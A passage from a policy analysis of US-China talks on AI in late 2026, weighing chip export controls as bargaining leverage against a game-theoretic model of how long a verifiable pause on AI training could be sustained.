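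Trump also announced that the two countries would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details. That was a change from his earlier insistence that regulation would help China win. But during the same trip he said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology. A binding limit on training would be hard to reconcile with that position.

Lower-level military contacts have continued. Officials from the two armed forces held crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November and maritime safety talks in Shanghai later that month (Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026)). These talks didn't concern AI limits, but they give both sides some practice in explaining accidents to each other. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

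### Leverage or obstacle?

Chip restrictions could give Washington something to trade for Chinese cooperation. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the November rule on renting chips, which suggests Beijing would value its removal. Access to H200 chips is worth much less as an offer. Bessent said China had ordered few of them, and Trump said he would accept selling China no chips at all.

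The restrictions have not stopped the talks so far. The Commerce Department released the rental rule three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, warned in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that such measures could damage relations if the two sides didn't manage them. China gives up very little by continuing to talk, so its willingness to do so is weak evidence that it would accept inspectors while still under chip controls.

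An American offer to lift the chip controls might persuade China to sign a pause agreement, but Gan's model suggests that lifting them would also leave less time to catch a violation. In the model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip restrictions, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. This gives the leader more time to discover a secret project. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months.

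Keeping the controls can also weaken an agreement if they convince both governments that the United States would probably win a race, because China would then gain less from a pause that preserved the existing balance. In the model, raising the leader's expected share of control after a race from 50% to 55% moves the last supportable month from 18.9 to 10.8, and raising it to 60% moves it to 2.9. Gan doesn't estimate how much chip controls would change that share, so the model doesn't show whether the controls help or hurt overall.

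Cheaper monitoring would make the trade less risky. If monitoring cost half as much, even two countries with equal compute and a six-month gap could start an agreement. Better protection against copying would also help. Halving diffusion lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, more than twice the gain from the hardware restriction. The United States could then relax some chip controls and still keep some of its time to respond.

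Trump may have less to offer if Congress passes the chip bills now attached to the defence package. A president can relax a Commerce Department rule during negotiations, but the AI OVERWATCH Act would give Congress time to block some of the licences he promised. Restrictions that are harder to remove are more useful for slowing a rival country's military, but they are less useful in negotiations with that country.
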